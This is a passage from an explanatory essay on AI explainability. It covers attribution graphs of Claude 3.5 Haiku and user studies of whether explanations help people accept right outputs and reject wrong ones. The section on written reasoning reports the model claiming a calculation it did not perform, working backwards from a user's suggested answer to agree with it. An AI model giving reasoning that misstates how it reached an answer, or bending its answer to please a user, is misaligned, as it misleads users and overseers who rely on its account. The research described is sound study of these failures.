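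The two methods can fail differently. In the simplified picture above, the last digit limits the answer to numbers such as 85, 95 and 105, and the rough estimate chooses among them. An estimate below 90 would select 85, an error of ten. Someone using the model's written account to check the answer would check a carry that never took place and have no reason to ask about the estimate.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of a journal's volume 36, which meant adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, a year ending in 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that part of the mechanism carries over to very different inputs. The researchers don't know what causes the model to add in such a text, and a user would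 need to know that to predict when the model will go wrong.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of what they miss is where a user would look for an error.

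The model correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature for words that follow "(B)". It didn't show how the model selected 1945, because the model did that through attention, which the method holds fixed. A graph for a wrong choice might look much the same except for the letter.

A per-input explanation can also miss why a model invented an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up a fact about someone it doesn't know, something may have wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features. A standard graph leaves this out because it shows only active features. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which requires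 knowing what to compare.

When a request contained misspelt words in mixed upper and lower case, error terms filled almost the whole part of the graph that covered those words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for novel inputs, although the graph at least shows where the explanation is missing, which a saliency map doesn't.

One graph also doesn't establish a general mechanism. Its error terms and attention pattern are specific to one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. The features may also be too specific to carry over. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They also tried to find general mechanisms in the weights between features, which are the same for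 every prompt. This worked for two-digit addition, where they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. Elsewhere, many strong connections had no effect in practice because they linked features that are never active together.

Other researchers can now test the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that can draw these graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Franco and colleagues' 2026 method fills one of the gaps by tracing the causes of attention, though so far only for right answers.

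### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the explanation users see most often. Lindsey and colleagues compared such reasoning with attribution graphs on problems that included a calculation. For the square root of 64, the graph showed that the model calculated 8, as it had written. For the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote a value but the graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers add that their method might have missed one.

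In a third version, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards to this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's working changed to match. For the square root, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

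When the model used the hint, its written steps led to the user's answer whether or not that answer was right, so reasoning that agreed with the user was no evidence that the user was right. The examples were artificial, and the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find. Their graphs also didn't explain why the model used the hint.

A person can check each step of written reasoning as an argument, even if the model didn't follow those steps to reach its answer. Adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens proves that 36 + 59 is 95, although the model found the answer in another way. A calculator shows that the cosine of 23,423 is about 0.76 in radians or 0.92 in degrees, not 0.8. But a user who checks every step is no longer relying on the model. Relying on it because the steps seem plausible could mean accepting a false one, since the false cosine looked as plausible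 as the true square root.

### Errors that show and errors that don't

None of these experiments measured how often a given explanation accompanies right outputs and how often it accompanies wrong ones, so nobody can yet put numbers into the formula for the odds. They do indicate which kinds of error a user could hope to notice on a novel input:

| Explanation | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
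| Saliency map or attribution scores | Dependence on a visible feature that the user knows is irrelevant | A cue the user doesn't suspect or can't see, and relevant features that the model combines wrongly |
| Direct query | A wrong response to a change that the user thought of trying | A wrong response to any other change |
| Attribution graph | A false intermediate step, if the method can trace it | Errors that arise in attention, in inactive features or in the unexplained remainder |
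| Written reasoning | A false statement or a step that doesn't follow | A different process that actually produced the answer |

Every explanation method that applies to the pneumonia model could fail to tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, and a detector would fail too. The model's calculation for a patient with asthma would stay the same after the hospital changed how it treats such patients, so any explanation of that calculation would also stay the same. A doctor could object to the role of asthma, but the objection would have applied equally to the earlier, correct predictions.

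## Do people rely more wisely when shown either kind of explanation?

Even an explanation that differs between right and wrong outputs doesn't help if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Relying on a model well means accepting its right outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, so an experiment has to count how often people do each.

A rise in accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability p. A user accepts a share A of its right answers and a share B of its wrong ones, and gives the opposite answer whenever they reject one. Then

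user's accuracy = p · A + (1 − p) · (1 − B).

Users rely on a model better when they accept more of its right answers (a higher A), fewer of its wrong ones (a lower B), or both. But if the model is right 84% of the time (p = 0.84) and both A and B rise by ten percentage points, the user's accuracy rises by 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8 points, even though the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

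### A price model in full view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats, most of them with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Some people also saw the model's formula, which was its complete algorithm, while for others the model was a black box. The formula used either all eight facts or two. The two-fact version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

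In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ten ordinary flats, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact black box. On average, people would have done better by adopting the model's price.

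The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its price by $700,000. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both groups stayed about equally close to the model's price. People who had no model estimated the second flat's price more accurately than people who had one.

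The later experiments tested possible reasons for this:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
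| 4 | 800 | Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, and half the people saw a warning about unusual flats | Worse with the formula visible, but no clear difference with the warning |

One possible reason is that people who knew the formula worked out the inflated price themselves and then stuck to that guess. This can explain at most part of the difference, which remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the formula had made the price look justified. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight terms of the longer formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them and at estimating prices.

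The third experiment also measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. Seeing the two-fact formula made no clear difference on this measure either.

### Highlighted words and wrong advice

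Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that many earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had used models more accurate than their users. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Such a gain is hard to interpret, because people would have improved more by accepting every answer the AI gave.

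They therefore chose questions on which the model and people were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, many of whom failed a screening test, leaving about 100 in each condition. Some saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME usually picked the most influential words, which were highlighted in the text. For logic questions, the explanation was a short argument written by a person.

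On all three tasks, people helped by the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. On beer reviews, people averaged 89% accuracy when shown the model's confidence score and 88% when highlighted words were added. Explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions when the model was wrong.

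For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to be wary of the model because they found out after each review whether their answer was right. Explanations may therefore do less harm when users can already judge the answer, but those users also need explanations less.

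The researchers tried to improve the explanations by highlighting evidence for both answers, by doing so only when the model was unsure, and by using phrases selected by a person rather than by LIME. None of these changes significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score alone. People's own reports are a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-selected highlights rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

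The confidence score was hard to improve on because it separated right answers from wrong ones. In each set of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 answers it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25. High confidence therefore raised the odds of a right answer from about 5 to 1 to 24 to 1. These figures include only eight errors per set, and the researchers had adjusted the scores using similar reviews. Such a score can fail badly on an unusual input, as KataGo's did when it was losing a circular group.

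### Predicting the model on new inputs

If explanations teach people how a model works, people should be able to predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted the outputs of models that judged film reviews or estimated whether a person earned over $50,000. The models were wrong on half of the chosen cases, so students couldn't succeed by always giving the true answer.

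The researchers used two tests. In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the *counterfactual* test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output, then with one.

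Besides LIME and anchors, the study included *prototypes*, which point to a similar case that the model has learned to use for comparison, and *decision boundaries*, which show a series of small edits that reverses the output. The table gives the change in students' accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
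|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, although these comparisons overlap. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. But no group repeated the tests without explanations, so some of the gains may have come from practice.

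The forward test is the most relevant to novel inputs, because students had to apply what they learned from explained cases to cases without an explanation. No method clearly helped them do this. The students could not look back at the examples, and some found them hard to remember, so a user with a written summary might do better.

One item in the counterfactual test shows the difficulty. The model judged a review positive, and the anchor for that output was the word "bittersweet". In the altered review, "teary" replaced that word, so the anchor no longer applied and didn't help students predict the new output, which was negative. Across all the types of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

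Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that students predicted the model's outputs better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

Because such studies are slow, some researchers replace the people with a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and uses its success to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can predict outputs without using the explanations. If they do, a good score isn't evidence that the explanations help people.

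### Clinicians with a biased model

Clinicians might do better than students or online workers, because they know which reasons for a diagnosis make sense. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

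Each clinician saw some predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that figure:

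| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better in both rows. But with the biased model, the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm done by the biased predictions.

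This should have been a favourable case for explaining single outputs, because the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In one case from the University of Michigan's version of the article, the patient did not have pneumonia and the heatmap clearly marked areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Explanations seemed to work better in the wolf and husky experiment, but the students there only had to recognise snow. Clinicians had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was responding to age. Jabbour likewise says clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

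Heatmaps also added little in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons. The surgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second gain was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counts this study among the eight with the lowest risk of bias.

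### Explanations in ordinary language

A language model can explain a prediction in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap and may also be easier to believe. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to accept long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that users reject good advice less often without an equal rise in how often they accept bad advice.

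Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a study of skin disease that compared four displays. People saw a prediction with a confidence level, either alone or with similar images, a heatmap or a language model's explanation. Non-experts, who judged whether moles were cancerous, became more accurate with every display, but mostly because they deferred to an accurate model. They deferred most to the language model's explanations, whether these were right or wrong, and found vague explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when they had seen a language model's explanation.

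Primary care clinicians resisted the wrong advice and did best when shown only the prediction. Orson Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that clinicians compare an explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form one. That is plausible, but the clinicians also had the much harder task of listing possible skin diseases, while the non-experts answered a yes-or-no question about a mole.

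People also deferred more if they saw the explanation before making their own diagnosis. This fits the third flat-price experiment, in which seeing the formula did no harm to people who had already estimated the prices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts 20 studies that asked for people's answers both before and after advice, and only four that showed the advice from the start. If answering first makes people more careful, most of these studies may underestimate how much people defer in ordinary use.

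*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates accepting right advice from overriding wrong advice, the two parts of appropriate reliance. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain must therefore have come from accepting right advice more often. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

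### The missing comparison

We know of no trial or meta-analysis that compares how well users reject wrong outputs when some are given an account of the whole model and others an explanation of each output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a visible model with a hidden one, while Bansal and colleagues explained only single outputs. The two studies' tasks and users differed too much for us to tell from their results which kind of explanation is better.

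*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) comes closest to a comparison, by looking at whether systems should add global explanations to local ones. In some of the studies it covers, global explanations helped people understand the model and avoid trusting it too much, but in others they only added to people's workload. The survey suggests that the task explains the difference. Global explanations seemed useful when people had to judge a forecast from data, such as the risk that someone would reoffend, and unnecessary when they could check the answer by reading a text. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies differed in many other ways.

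These studies also provide little evidence about the kind of understanding that researchers seek when they reverse-engineer a network. None of the user studies described here showed people a learned algorithm that researchers had recovered from a neural network, together with the inputs on which it was correct. The flat-price model was simple enough to print on the screen, and other global explanations often just summarise average behaviour.

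### Certifying a model and using one

An expert who certifies a domain can spend weeks looking for inputs on which the algorithm fails, and can test each suspicion. Users reading a display in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds to judge a review. The poor results from users therefore don't show that an expert would learn nothing from the same information.

In the flat-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the unusual flats by looking at the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. But seeing the same formula made participants less likely to correct those mistakes.

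The people who build models have been the main users of explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations, about 30 of them on how their organisations had used explanations. The most common users were machine-learning engineers, who used explanations of single outputs to find faults before releasing a model. In some organisations, loan officers and content moderators also used them. Nobody reported deploying global explanations, though some had studied them in research.

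Organisations kept explanations from end users for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading correlation, so some organisations had an expert check them first. Some methods were too slow to run while a user waited, or risked revealing private data. The interviews were mostly with organisations in one partnership on responsible AI. They describe practice around 2019, which may have changed since language models began to explain their answers to the public.

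Engineers can make the same mistakes as users. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. An expert's certification of a model therefore needs support from proofs or tests that someone else can check.

A user also needs much less information than the expert. For the adder, the rule about units digits is enough. The warning in the fourth flat-price experiment similarly told people only that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. It led people to correct the model's price more, on average, and removed any clear disadvantage from seeing the formula. But the warning appeared only on flats that the model had priced far too high, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would keep heeding such warnings if many were false alarms.
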